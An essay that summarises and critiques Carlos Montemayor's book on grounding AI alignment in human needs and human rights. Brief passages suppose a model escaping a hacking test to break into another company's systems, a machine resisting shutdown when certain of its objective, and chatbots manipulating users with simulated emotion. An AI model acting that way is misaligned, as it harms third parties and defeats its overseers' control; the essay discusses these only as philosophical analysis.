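# Carlos Montemayor's The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence: the central argument

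## The book, its structure and its argument in outline

Carlos Montemayor's *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a work of philosophy about what would make a machine intelligent and what standards it and its makers should have to meet. Montemayor thinks that artificial intelligence (AI) should serve needs that all human beings share, and that the right framework for it is international human rights law, which already protects many of those needs. He rejects the more familiar proposals that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences or that engineers should build the one true moral theory into it. Most of the book, though, is about intelligence itself. Montemayor thinks that intelligence consists in satisfying one's own needs by one's own powers, and that the most important of these powers is attention, the capacity to pick out relevant information and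 ignore the rest.

Montemayor is a professor of philosophy at San Francisco State University who works mainly on attention and consciousness. Before this book, he wrote with Harry Haladjian on how one can occur without the other, and with Abrol Fairweather on a theory of knowledge centred on attention. In the book's acknowledgments, he credits his late colleague Anita Silvers with convincing him to combine the philosophy of AI with its politics.

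Bloomsbury Academic published Montemayor's book online on 17 January 2023 and in print on 23 February. Montemayor and his university paid for the open-access edition, which is free to read under a Creative Commons licence. The system he discusses most often is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built before ChatGPT, and much of what he reports about the blunders of such systems is now out of date. His main claims don't depend on those blunders, because he holds that a machine could match human performance exactly and still lack intelligence if it had no needs of its own.

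### Several alignment problems

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system's behavior fit human values. Montemayor treats it as several problems, though people mostly discuss it as one. His reason is that people value things in different domains, and success in one can mean failure in another. The three domains he names are the moral, the epistemic (concerning knowledge and evidence) and the political.

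Montemayor's best illustration comes from Mark Twain. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim, who has escaped from slavery, while believing that it is wrong to help him. The law and customs of the time support that belief, and if Finn acted consistently on it, he would hand Jim over. Montemayor adopts the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's reading, in which Finn notices Jim's dignity, is guided by it, and loses sight of his belief. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgment akrasia, and they normally count it as a fault. Here the incoherence is to Finn's credit, because he gets the moral alignment right by ignoring what he knows about his society's rules.

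Whether that story shows a conflict between the moral and the epistemic depends on what "wrong" means in it. If Finn's belief is a moral one, it is false, and better knowledge would have led him to the same place as his sympathy did, so there is no conflict. Montemayor gets the conflict by explicitly treating the belief as a true one about what law and respectable opinion forbid. Even on that reading, the example has some relevance to AI, because a machine that had learned with perfect accuracy what Finn's neighbours believed, and always acted on it, would have sent Jim back.

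Institutions face the same conflict. A court may refuse to consider good evidence because the police obtained it illegally, giving up a chance at the truth to protect privacy and due process. Montemayor also considers *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools. He argues that the judges should have ruled the same way even if they had seen good evidence that ending segregation would damage the economy and lower educational standards, because segregation violated the dignity of children and no benefit could make up for that.

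The political cases are about values, such as freedom, that everybody professes but applies differently. A driver may experience limits on fuel use as a loss of freedom, although a ruined environment would close off many more choices than the regulation does. When Mexico signed the North American Free Trade Agreement, its government gave members of Indigenous communities individual property rights, supposedly to liberate them. These communities had met their needs by holding property in common, and the change took that arrangement away. Montemayor concludes from such cases that personal preferences vary too much to align anything with. He proposes to start instead from human needs and capacities, which vary much less from person to person.

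Montemayor thinks a machine could in principle come to share our epistemic needs, and so become a source of knowledge that people have reason to trust. He doubts that it could share our moral needs, which he thinks depend on feeling. If he is right, nobody will solve every kind of alignment at once.

### Where the book stands among worries about AI

In a long interview about the book, the AITEC Podcast's *#2 Carlos Montemayor*, he sorts the approaches to AI risk into three groups.

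One group is about superintelligence. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers have discussed the "singularity", a point at which AI systems as capable as humans copy and improve themselves so quickly that humanity falls far behind. On the AITEC Podcast, Montemayor calls this speculative and rather Hollywood-like, though not entirely unjustified, and complains that it leaves policymakers with little to do except stop the technology. He is less dismissive in the book. In the preface he compares AI to the atomic bomb, and in the introduction he describes AI with human-level generality as the biggest threat, because it would be autonomous and much faster than us.

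Montemayor keeps this literature's fear of being "left behind", but he blames a few rich and powerful people who hold machine intelligence as an industrial or military secret and shut everyone else out of the production of knowledge. This can happen without any machine rebelling, and he describes it as business as usual.

Another group of work deals with value alignment, including in ordinary systems such as a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians. Montemayor adopts this aim and likes that it leads to rules an industry can follow. He objects to versions in which the AI serves one owner or customer at a time. His main opponent on this point is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to serve human preferences. On the AITEC Podcast, Montemayor calls such an approach commercial and his own political.

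The remaining group deals with harm that AI is already doing. Montemayor mentions Ruha Benjamin's work on racial and other bias in AI, and Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which is about the technology's harm to the environment, workers and society. He feels closest to this literature, and on the AITEC Podcast he calls it a source of inspiration. He takes from it his concern with power and his sense that the problem is a present one, though he may take too much. In the preface he writes that AI technology is not benefiting humanity "in any clear or measurable way", a sweeping claim that he doesn't support with figures.

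Montemayor sees his contribution as asking what intelligence is before asking how to regulate it. Much of what people call AI is powerful automation, he argues, and good policy may be enough for that. But intelligence produces knowledge, which he told the AITEC Podcast should never be the private property of a few companies. He says there is no Chinese or American intelligence, any more than there is a Chinese or American science, so the framework for AI should be international. This inference needs more support, because arithmetic is also the same everywhere and that doesn't mean an international body should run the schools. His comparison with nuclear proliferation is more persuasive, since it depends on effects that cross borders and would also apply to very powerful automation.

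### The plan of the book

In the preface, Montemayor divides the book's eight chapters into two groups, though the table of contents does not. The first five chapters cover mind and intelligence in about 160 pages. The last three cover collective agency, law and human rights in fewer than 70 pages, 19 of which belong to the final chapter, where he makes his human rights proposal. He says readers interested mainly in politics may concentrate on the last three chapters, but he encourages them to read the whole book in order because the account of dignity near the end depends on the account of intelligence at the start.

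In chapter 1 Montemayor asks what intelligence is, what AI researchers have taken it to be, and what makes artificial intelligence artificial. In chapter 2 he sets out his hierarchy of needs, an agent's ranking of its needs by how much it values them, and uses it to explain control, trust and several kinds of AI risk. In chapter 3, on knowledge, he argues that attention is enough to make an agent responsible for its conclusions, whether or not it has conscious experience. He is much more sceptical in chapter 4, where he argues that a machine without feelings would lack genuine moral agency however attentive it was, so designers would need another way to make it behave ethically. Chapter 5 covers needs that depend on conscious experience, including aesthetic and spiritual ones.

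Montemayor begins the political half of the book in chapter 6 by asking whether AI systems are more like corporations and agencies than like individual people. His example on the AITEC Podcast is NASA, which has a great deal of knowledge and can go to court, though no one worries about what it feels. In chapter 7, on authority, he draws on the sociologist Max Weber to consider why people obey, when they ought to, and what happens if whoever controls the production of knowledge also gains political power. In chapter 8 he explains human dignity and human rights in terms of human needs, following the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who hold that freedom is the real ability to live a life one has reason to value.

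Montemayor's central thesis, stated in the introduction, is that attention is the best way to understand the autonomy that makes an agent intelligent. He means attention as psychologists and philosophers use the word, not the mechanism of the same name in language models. He agrees with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who warns against "wishful mnemonics", the habit of giving computing techniques unwarranted psychological names. He calls AI humanitarian to the extent that it benefits humanity as a whole, which is different from meeting the standards of some ethical theory or some country's legal code.

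### The argument step by step

Montemayor doesn't lay the whole argument out in one place. Put together from the introduction and the later chapters, it goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the autonomous satisfaction of needs. An agent is intelligent only if it satisfies its needs because of its own abilities, and not through luck or somebody else's control.
2. In humans and animals, attention is the capacity that makes this possible. It selects what bears on the agent's needs and suppresses what doesn't, and because it is under the agent's control, it gives others a basis for trusting the agent and holding it responsible.
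3. Attention can occur without consciousness, but moral concern probably can't. A machine could therefore become a genuine knower if it had needs and motives of its own. It could at best imitate a moral agent. Present systems, having no needs, only imitate both.
4. Human beings have similar needs, and so they tend to attend to the same things and to value them in similar ways. This is how people manage to align their values with one another, as far as they do, and alignment with machines has to start from shared needs too.
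5. Having these needs, and above all the need for autonomy, is what gives human beings their dignity, and it entitles them to protection whatever their culture or nationality. Human rights rest on human needs. This is the step at which the theory of mind becomes a political proposal.
6. International human rights law protects these needs, and most states have already agreed to it, notably in two United Nations treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. International human rights should therefore govern AI.

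The claim about dignity differs in kind from the claims above it in the list, which describe how minds work and how people come to agree. Somebody could accept all of those and still deny that anyone has a right to anything, and a human rights lawyer could believe that rights exist to protect basic needs without having any opinion about attention. The notion of a need connects the two halves of the book. In the early chapters, a need is mostly a condition that an agent has to meet in order to function, such as representing its surroundings accurately. By the last chapter, needs have become a basis for what states owe people. I think the main question for a critic of the book is whether one notion can serve both purposes.

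Montemayor also gives a shorter argument for the political conclusion, one that doesn't depend on the philosophy of mind. In the preface he appeals to basic fairness, arguing that if industry is going to manufacture intelligence, all of humanity should benefit from it and have access to it. He adds that these problems are urgent whether or not machines ever become genuinely intelligent. This makes his proposal easier to defend than it would be on the long argument alone, since a reader can reject the theory of attention and still want human rights to constrain AI. He uses the long argument in chapter 8 to answer an objection from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who favours an international consensus based on human rights but points out that someone still has to say which rights AI should respect. The appeal to fairness leaves that question open, and Montemayor thinks an account of human needs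 can answer it.

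## Attention, needs and what would make a machine intelligent

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, use a definition of intelligence typical of computer science. It comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to adapt and to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Montemayor applies this definition to tree ferns, which have thrived in difficult and varied environments for much longer than humans have. Ferns therefore seem to count as intelligent, and a definition that includes them won't help anyone tell an intelligent machine from a merely complicated one.

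In Montemayor's view, ferns seem to lack cognitive needs. A fern keeps itself alive, but unlike an animal, it doesn't have to work out where it is or what is around it. He takes from Julien Offray de La Mettrie, an eighteenth-century French materialist, the idea that the more needs an organism has, the more intelligent it is, and that a being with no needs has no mind. The theory of attention describes the abilities a creature uses to meet its needs.

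### What attention does

Montemayor's example is shopping for fruit. The shopper looks for the right color, then also for glossiness, because the glossy fruit is better. Meanwhile she keeps track of the rest of the list, the time, where she has to go next, whom she has to call and what she is making for dinner. She is conscious of very little of this.

Attention does several jobs in Montemayor's account. It selects information, holding on to it as it becomes more relevant. It also inhibits, so that the shopper never has to consider the color of the floor and reject it. A creature that had to check every fact for relevance would never act. Attention starts searches and stops them, ideally when the answer is good enough to act on, even if the evidence is poor. It also integrates, fitting the small search for a ripe fruit into the larger task of making dinner. When attention does these things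 well, Montemayor calls them virtues, in the old sense of excellences or skills.

Montemayor emphasizes the ability to start a search. Many systems can solve a problem they are given, but he thinks an intelligent creature also finds out which problems are worth solving, and that this is why curiosity is part of intelligence.

Integration matters most for safety. Suppose you tell a robot to get you coffee now, and it crashes into the coffee shop or throws the coffee at you. It has done what you asked, perhaps more reliably than any human would, but it treated the coffee as an isolated goal when you have more important ones, such as staying alive. Montemayor thinks that a very reliable system without this kind of integration is likely to cause disaster, and that making it more reliable won't help.

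### Trust, responsibility and the squirrel in the park

A practiced driver is unaware of most of what her eyes and hands are doing. Montemayor still counts these movements as things she does, and is therefore responsible for, because they all serve her plan of getting somewhere, unlike her digestion. Psychologists have found that racial bias can lead people to mistake a hand tool for a gun. Montemayor accepts the uncomfortable consequence that people are responsible for this mistake, even though the bias works on them unconsciously. Many readers will prefer the weaker claim that people are responsible for correcting such a bias once they know they have it.

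Trust depends on the same kind of control. You can rely on a fridge to keep food cold, but you can trust a teacher on a huge range of subjects, including ones you hadn't thought to ask about, because she can see what matters and go beyond the question she was asked. Her success comes from abilities she controls, and you can ask her to explain herself.

Montemayor often puts this difference in terms of luck. He takes an example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who asked Google when the first bridge was built and got back an iron bridge from 1779. He says even a correct answer would have been an accident. This seems wrong about any system that gets nearly all its answers right, and a chess program doesn't beat people by luck. He more or less admits this later in the same chapter, where he lists mechanical automation among the things that can make success non-accidental. So the difference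 between the fridge and the teacher must be in who deserves the credit, which for the fridge is its manufacturer, rather than in luck.

People also attend to things together, and Montemayor thinks this is how they come to agree. When two friends walking in a park see a squirrel and one points to it, their judgments match because the squirrel is there and both are attending to it. They also have to agree on why they are looking. Friends sharing a joke and biologists identifying a species may look at the same animal for different reasons, but the two people in each pair understand what the other is doing because they share a larger activity. Montemayor extends this to things nobody can see, such as money, states and rights, which let millions of strangers coordinate because they all expect one another to take these things seriously.

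Joint attention to values is harder to explain than joint attention to a squirrel, because there is no visible object for people to share. Montemayor borrows from the philosopher Graham Oddie, who believes that values are real and have causal powers, but he doesn't want to commit himself to that view. He says only that something has to serve as the common object, and he looks for it in the needs that people share. Shared needs are an unreliable source of agreement, though. Two villages that need the same well may both attend to it closely, understand each other's interest in it, and still go to war over it. Joint attention explains how people come to focus on the same object, but not why they would then treat each other decently, which Montemayor leaves to his account of dignity.

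### Two systems with the same score

Montemayor distinguishes two kinds of intelligence that could succeed at exactly the same tasks. An intensionally equivalent intelligence (IEI) attends to the tasks because it has cognitive needs of its own, which success helps to satisfy. An extensionally equivalent intelligence (EEI) optimizes on the problems it is given, with nothing at stake for it, and people have to supply those problems and interpret the results.

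The names come from logic. The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is roughly its meaning. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" apply to more or less the same animals but mean different things. Similarly, an EEI system has the same successes as an intelligent agent, but something different produces them. An IEI system must have motives of its own and attention that serves them, though it doesn't have to be made of the same stuff as an animal.

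Montemayor thinks all existing AI is EEI at best. He wavers over whether that makes it intelligent. The glossary describes EEI as strictly a simulation of intelligence, but in chapter 4 he writes that both kinds should count as intelligent. He consistently denies that an EEI system is an agent.

AI has improved enormously since Montemayor wrote this. But on his definitions, even proving a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades could not show that an AI system was more than EEI, because he allows from the start that an EEI system might outperform humans at everything.

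Still, such a proof would be a problem for his view. In chapter 3 he uses mathematical discovery as one of his best examples of human attention. He says Descartes could sense that algebra and geometry must be connected, and that this tacit sense guided the search for proofs. A system that finds a hard proof also has to pursue the promising lines, drop the others and stop when the proof is complete. If this is good evidence of attention in Descartes, then only the machine's lack of needs is left to disqualify it. One might add that people chose the conjecture, and Montemayor does care a lot about who chooses the problems. But if a system came up with good research questions of its own, he could call that a simulation too.

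To find out whether a machine had needs, we could look at what it does when nobody has given it a task, what it will give up to get something, and whether it keeps trying after the rewards stop. Motives usually show up in behavior like this, though not in success rates. Gabriel and Ghazavi similarly treat compassion and care in machines as standing dispositions, defined by what a system would do across many different circumstances. Montemayor warns that behavior is a poor guide to motives, since anger and faith can produce the same act. That is true of a single act but much less true of everything a creature would do over a lifetime. If he would still apply the label "EEI" to a machine that matched an animal in all these respects, then no observation could count against his view, and it is hard to know what he means when he says that today's systems have no needs.

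### Knowing without feeling

Montemayor rejects the common argument that machines don't know anything because they aren't conscious. Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to feel pain or see red. He thinks attention can work without it. People with blindsight, for example, can respond to things they are not aware of seeing. He and Harry Haladjian have argued that basic forms of attention evolved before the human kind of consciousness.

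Montemayor's main opponent in chapter 3 is the philosopher Paul Boghossian. Both think that drawing a conclusion is something a person does and is responsible for. Boghossian thinks that it also rests on a conscious intuition that the conclusion follows from the premises, though habit may later make the step automatic. He denies that animals or computers infer anything. Montemayor replies that people constantly judge whether sentences are grammatical, using principles that they have never been conscious of and that linguists need years of training to state.

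Boghossian could answer that grammar is a process in the speaker's brain, like the processing in the retina, which Montemayor agrees is not inference. Montemayor would then have to say what makes an unconscious process belong to the person and not just to her brain. His answer is that she controls it and it serves her needs, so the argument again depends on needs. He thinks a machine with needs could be a knower in the full sense, and perhaps an unusually good one, because it would have no hunger or tiredness to distract it.

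Montemayor thinks moral agency is different because it requires feeling. He uses the psychologist Jamil Zaki's division of empathy into three parts: sharing someone's emotion, recognizing it, and wanting to help. An attentive machine could recognize emotions and might offer help as a result, but it couldn't share them, since on Montemayor's view feelings depend on a living body. People can also have one of these abilities without the others. Psychopaths, for example, can be very good at recognizing what others feel while having no remorse. A machine could therefore be IEI as a knower but no better than EEI as a moral agent. Montemayor agrees with Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers, that simulated feeling is never feeling, even though simulated thinking may be thinking.

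The dissociation between attention and consciousness suggests that a machine could attend without feeling anything, but it gives no reason to think that a machine couldn't feel. For that, Montemayor needs the further claim that consciousness is rooted in biology, and he relies heavily on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work on how emotion depends on signals from the body. That work is about creatures with bodies, so it can't rule out feelings arising in some other way. In the glossary Montemayor says only that moral agency "may" require consciousness, which seems about right, but in chapter 4 he says that autonomous moral AI is impossible in principle, which goes well beyond his evidence.

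Other philosophers set the bar for moral agency much lower. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe the view of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that a system can be a moral agent, with or without feelings, if it interacts with its environment, can change its own state without being prompted, and can revise the rules by which it does so. This may be a reasonable test for deciding what to hold accountable for a harm, but it wouldn't satisfy Montemayor, who wants to know whether the system cares about anyone, as Huckleberry Finn cares about Jim.

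The practical danger is manipulation. People respond to signs of emotion without deciding to, so a machine that displays those signs can move them even though it feels nothing. Montemayor says that simulated emotion is always manipulative, at least in ordinary human life. This is too strong, because a tired nurse who puts on a cheerful face for a frightened patient is simulating an emotion and doing nothing wrong. His comparison with psychopaths also doesn't suit today's systems if he is right that they have no needs, because a psychopath exploits people for his own ends and a machine without needs has none. If a present-day chatbot manipulates its users, the company that profits from their attachment is more likely to be responsible. The comparison fits a future IEI machine much better, since it would have needs of its own, read people well and feel nothing for them, yet Montemayor thinks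 we could come to trust such a machine as a source of knowledge.

### The dilemma against Russell

In chapter 2 Montemayor turns his account of autonomy against Stuart Russell, who wants to replace machines that pursue their own objectives with "beneficial" machines that pursue ours. The argument goes like this:

1. Genuine intelligence is autonomous.
2. An autonomous agent is not subservient to anybody else's goals.
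3. So a genuinely intelligent machine would not be subservient.
4. Beneficial machines, as Russell conceives them, have to be subservient.
5. So a beneficial machine is not genuinely intelligent. It's a tool, and a genuinely intelligent machine would be out of our control.

Montemayor says that this is a problem in principle, which no technique for building AI could solve.

Russell can accept part of the conclusion. The first premise is Montemayor's definition of intelligence, and Russell uses a different one. If a machine could cure diseases and run power grids safely, he would have little reason to mind that it was a tool by Montemayor's definition.

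The argument also leaves out the most distinctive part of Russell's proposal. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he suggests that a machine's only aim should be to realize human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from what people do. The uncertainty is a safety measure. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Uncertainty gives it a reason to let them, because a person who reaches for the switch probably has information about human preferences that the machine lacks.

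Such a machine also would not do whatever it was told. If someone wants to reach the top of Mount Everest, taking her there by helicopter would defeat the purpose, and Russell thinks a well-designed machine should understand that. He worries that people will grow lazy and dependent, and he imagines machines that refuse to help for this reason. Montemayor discusses the Everest case and quotes the passage about refusing, but he still describes Russell's machines as subservient.

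Doctors seem to be a counterexample to the second premise. A doctor takes on her patient's recovery as a goal, works nights for it, and sometimes puts it ahead of her own comfort and her own opinion of how the patient should live. Nobody thinks she has stopped being autonomous. Montemayor could reply that she isn't subservient, because she has needs of her own and can refuse or resign. That's true, but then an agent can be beneficial without being subservient, and the fourth premise fails. "Subservient" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means having no goals of one's own, the second premise is true, but Russell's machines could be beneficial without being subservient. If it means reliably serving other people's goals, then Russell does want that, but doctors show that autonomous agents can do it.

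Montemayor comes close to conceding this. He says some subservience is tolerable and even desirable, and only absolute subservience is incompatible with intelligence. A few paragraphs later he writes that an autonomous machine need not threaten humanity if its attention is well aligned with ours, though there can be no guarantee in advance.

There is still reason to worry. Conscience, training, the law and the need to earn a living all help keep doctors serving their patients. An autonomous machine might lose interest in helping us, and if Montemayor is right about feeling, it would have no sympathy to keep it helping. But what such a machine would be likely to do depends at least partly on how people design and check it, so a large part of the problem seems to be technical, although Montemayor said it was not.

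Montemayor is too relaxed about the other side of the dilemma. He writes that a fully subservient AI may pose no risk beyond the standard industrial kind that legislation already covers. Suppose a company tests how well a model can hack, and somebody forgets to cut the test off from the internet. The model treats the outside world as part of the test and breaks into another company's computers. Failing to isolate the test is an ordinary industrial fault, but ordinary industrial equipment doesn't respond to a setup error by looking for a way into other companies' computers.

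Montemayor could say that such a model isn't fully subservient. But by his standards it isn't autonomous either, because it pursues a goal that people gave it, though by means that nobody intended. He describes this kind of case in chapter 1, with the robot that fetches the coffee. He says the risk is new because a system that looks autonomous makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what it does.

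## From human needs to human rights

### Needs and preferences

Montemayor wants AI to serve human needs because people's needs differ much less than their preferences. One person wants a fast car and another would rather cycle, but both need clean air and some say in how they live. He takes this idea from Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach, which doesn't judge people's well-being by how satisfied they are.

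Montemayor defends limits on fuel use by saying that a ruined environment would take away more of a driver's options than the regulation does. Counting options makes his case weaker than it could be, because a defender of preferences could accept the calculation and just tell the driver to think further ahead. A better reason is that she needs her health for nearly everything else she might want to do, and she doesn't need a particular kind of engine, so a wider choice of cars wouldn't make up for damaged lungs.

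People can also agree on preferences that aren't good. Stuart Russell uses "preference" in a technical sense that covers anything a person might want, however trivial or important, because he hopes to avoid arguments about morality. Montemayor replies that someone still has to decide whose preferences count and which matter more. He says that people all over the world want pizza, porn and video games, and that a group of sadists could agree with one another.

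*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a similar flattening in how companies train language models. OpenAI asked the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to consider whether each answer was helpful, honest and harmless. Training then turned their judgments into a single reward signal, whether a judgment came from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

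AI systems can also change what people want. Montemayor discusses this late in the book, drawing on Shoshana Zuboff's work on companies that profit from predicting and modifying behavior. More recent work makes it a central concern. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects its users will look no better than one that has shaped them to want what it offers. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies the capability approach to the problem and describes an AI assistant that serves a person's stated goal while slowly making her less able to revise it. Needs are a more reliable standard than preferences here, because no app can remove a person's need for sleep. But an app might well change what she holds sacred, and Montemayor puts such needs at the top of his hierarchy.

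One can reject preferences as the basis for AI alignment without adopting needs instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach, with human flourishing as the aim. This approach can be much more specific than Montemayor's, since a list of human needs doesn't specify how a tutor should differ from a diagnostic tool. But people who can easily walk away have an advantage in negotiations, and a worker who badly needs her job may agree to software that watches her all day. To rule this out, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues need some idea of fair terms, which a set of protected needs could provide.

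### The hierarchy of needs

In chapter 2, Montemayor lists four basic kinds of need. Representational needs are to represent the world accurately, for instance to recognize objects and find one's way. Biological needs are what the body requires to stay healthy. Emotional needs draw people to one another and make life engaging, and rational needs are to give other people consistent reasons for what one does.

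He then turns to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose original hierarchy rose from physiological needs through safety, love and esteem to self-actualization, the fulfillment of one's potential. Maslow thought that the lower needs weaken as people meet them, so that someone who has eaten stops looking for food. The need for self-actualization grows instead, and a musician who plays better usually wants to play more. Maslow later added needs for knowledge and beauty and, at the top, a need for transcendence, which people may meet through faith, mystical experience or contact with nature. Montemayor's own "transcendental" needs are broader and include moral and cultural ones.

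Montemayor's hierarchy ranks needs by how much a person values them, not by how soon she would die without them. Everyone has to eat, but people also fast, keep dietary laws or give up meat, so their highest needs govern how they meet a biological one. To explain what Sen and Nussbaum mean by freedom, *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving, who may be just as hungry but has not chosen to be.

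Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that a life needs to be worthy of human dignity. Montemayor has no such list and leaves each person to rank their own needs. This respects the differences between people but gives him little to say when one person's needs conflict with another's.

Montemayor accepts utilitarian reasoning for some purposes, but he opposes building any single moral theory into every machine. In chapter 8 he matches different theories to different needs. Kantian theories, which treat some duties as binding whatever the consequences, suit some of the needs connected with autonomy. Theories based on maximizing utility suit representational, rational, biological and emotional needs. A health ministry could therefore use utilitarian reasoning to decide where to build clinics, but not to decide whether to experiment on prisoners.

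But many decisions involve both sorts of needs. If a patient wants to refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, Montemayor would presumably let her, since she ranks her faith above her survival. If her six-year-old son needs the transfusion instead, nobody knows how he would rank the two, and the division of labor between theories doesn't determine whether he should get it.

### The argument for resting rights on needs

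Montemayor's argument in chapter 8 goes like this:

1. Human rights are universal because they protect the dignity of every human being.
2. If dignity is universal, it must rest on something that all humans indisputably have, whatever their culture, politics or race.
3. This must depend on the cognitive and biological makeup that humans share.
4. The only way to explain the connection without reducing dignity to biology is to appeal to the needs people must satisfy to have a meaningful life with dignity.
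5. So human rights should rest on human needs.

Montemayor argues that people have rights because of the kind of individual they are, and above all because they need autonomy. He stresses that human DNA doesn't give anyone rights by itself.

The word "only" is too strong. Humans also share a capacity to suffer and a vulnerability to one another's violence, and someone could base rights on either without mentioning DNA. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) say that people can ground human rights in widely shared interests, in respect for freedom or in the dignity of human life, and that these rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. John Rawls called agreement of this kind, reached from different starting points, an overlapping consensus. Montemayor endorses the idea a page before his own argument.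 But if a Confucian and a Catholic can support the same right for different reasons, he doesn't need to show that both should support it for a third reason, and he may lose supporters by trying.

The fourth step is also circular as it stands. Montemayor wants needs to explain dignity, but he identifies the relevant needs as those people must meet to live with dignity. He could avoid this by relying on his other description of these needs, as conditions for a person's agency to work properly, which doesn't mention dignity.

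It is harder to see how one person's need becomes another person's duty. Someone whose kidneys have failed needs a kidney, but she has no right to her neighbor's spare one. Montemayor connects needs to duties by saying that dignity is intrinsically good to have and to protect. That is a moral claim, and Nussbaum is more open about making one. As *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* explains, she doesn't derive her norms from human nature, and she calls her approach ethical from the start.

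Prabhakaran and colleagues borrow a useful idea from the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks a right is a justified demand that society guarantee a good against standard threats. On this account, the kidney patient could have a claim to a working health service, but not to her neighbor's kidney. If Montemayor added Shue's idea and the moral premise that everyone's basic needs count equally, he would have most of what he wants. But he would then be defending a view about justice that his theory of intelligence does little to support.

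### Who has these needs?

Montemayor says that dignity depends especially on transcendental needs, and his argument requires these to be needs that everybody indisputably has. As evidence, he says that people feel stripped of their dignity when they can no longer satisfy these needs, as during the siege of Leningrad and in concentration camps, where people struggled to meet even their biological needs. He adds that none of us would choose to live like a farm animal, even with all our biological needs met.

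This is good evidence that people want more than survival, but not that they all want something spiritual or selfless. A man who cares about his friends, his dinner and his football team may have no wish to go beyond himself. If caring about such things counts as a transcendental need, these needs may be universal, but having them means little more than caring about something; if it doesn't, some people lack them. Montemayor also says that these needs concern how people should live, however they actually behave. But people have always disagreed about how to live, so this can't be the indisputable feature he was looking for.

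His account is most troubling when applied to people with severe cognitive disabilities. Some of them will never form a plan for their lives or rank their needs, so they seem to lack dignity if it comes from the need for autonomy that responsible and intelligent beings have. Montemayor surely doesn't want this conclusion. In a note, he says that anyone who uses the capability approach must also respect requirements of non-discrimination, and he cites work by the philosopher of disability Anita Silvers. But a rule against discrimination doesn't explain why these people have dignity.

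A theory of needs should handle this case well. A woman who can't speak or make plans still needs food, affection and freedom from pain, and she depends on other people for them more than most of us do. Her claims are as clear as anyone's if they rest on the needs she actually has. The difficulty comes from Montemayor's emphasis on the highest needs.

If he gave up that emphasis, animals would have claims too. He partly accepts this, saying that animals share our representational and emotional needs and even some moral ones, and that some rights might extend to them and perhaps one day to machines. But he worries that blurring the boundary between humans and other creatures could weaken the case for protecting human dignity for its own sake. Perhaps claims should follow needs, so that a pig has a claim to room to move but not to a fair trial. That seems right about pigs, but human needs also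 differ, so equality among humans would need some other basis.

### Two kinds of autonomy and two treaties

Montemayor divides autonomy into two kinds and matches them with the two kinds of liberty that Isaiah Berlin made famous. Agential autonomy is freedom to act without obstacles, and it corresponds to negative liberty, the absence of interference. Transcendental autonomy is freedom to flourish by meeting one's highest needs, and it corresponds to positive liberty, the ability to pursue one's most important purposes under one's own control. For example, a woman who was never taught to read has the negative liberty to read if nobody stops her, but she lacks the positive liberty.

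Montemayor finds both kinds of autonomy in international law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) protects agential autonomy through rights to life, free movement, assembly, expression and a fair trial, and it forbids torture and slavery without exception. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) protects transcendental autonomy through rights to education, health, social security, fair working conditions and participation in cultural life.

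The two treaties match the hierarchy of needs only roughly. Freedom of religion, which protects the spiritual needs at the top of the hierarchy, is in the ICCPR, while the rights to food and housing, which serve biological needs, are in the ICESCR. Both treaties open with the same article on self-determination, which Montemayor mentions only under the ICESCR. A fair trial requires the state to pay for judges and interpreters, while the right to form a trade union mostly requires it not to interfere. It would be simpler to read the treaties together as one list of what a decent life requires.

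Montemayor says that the two liberties pose a dilemma only while we are thinking about the power of the state. If we think about what people need, he argues, they need both. Philosophers often treat the two as rivals. Liberals fear that a state with the job of helping people flourish will decide for them what flourishing is. Their opponents reply that a state that only leaves people alone will abandon those who can't make use of their freedom.

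Montemayor is right that nobody should have to choose between learning to read and not being tortured. But the liberals feared power, and meeting people's needs takes power. If parents in a religious community want to take their daughter out of school at fourteen, they need to pass on their faith, and she needs an education that would allow her to leave the community. Thinking about these needs makes it clearer what is at stake for everyone, but an official still has to decide whether she goes to school. Montemayor hopes that AI attentive to our needs could be a counterweight to authoritarian governments. People would have much the same reason to fear such an AI if it had its own views about how they should flourish.

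### When rights collide

Iason Gabriel asked which human rights AI should respect. Rights against harm have wide support, but they only rule actions out, so they give designers little idea of what a system should aim at. Rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support in practice. Montemayor answers that AI should respect both kinds, because people need both. This tells designers which rights to include, but it doesn't address the lack of support, since a government may know that people need housing and still refuse to recognize a right to it.

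His answer also gives no way to decide between rights that conflict. Suppose a newspaper wants to report that a senior politician has dementia. Voters need to know whether he can do his job, and he needs to keep his medical records private. Montemayor's hierarchy can't settle this, because it ranks each person's needs by the value that person gives them, and the voters and the politician will rank theirs differently. In chapter 7 he admits that it is hard to rank needs for humanity as a whole, and says that this is what human rights are for. But that makes his argument circular, because he brought in needs to explain which rights matter.

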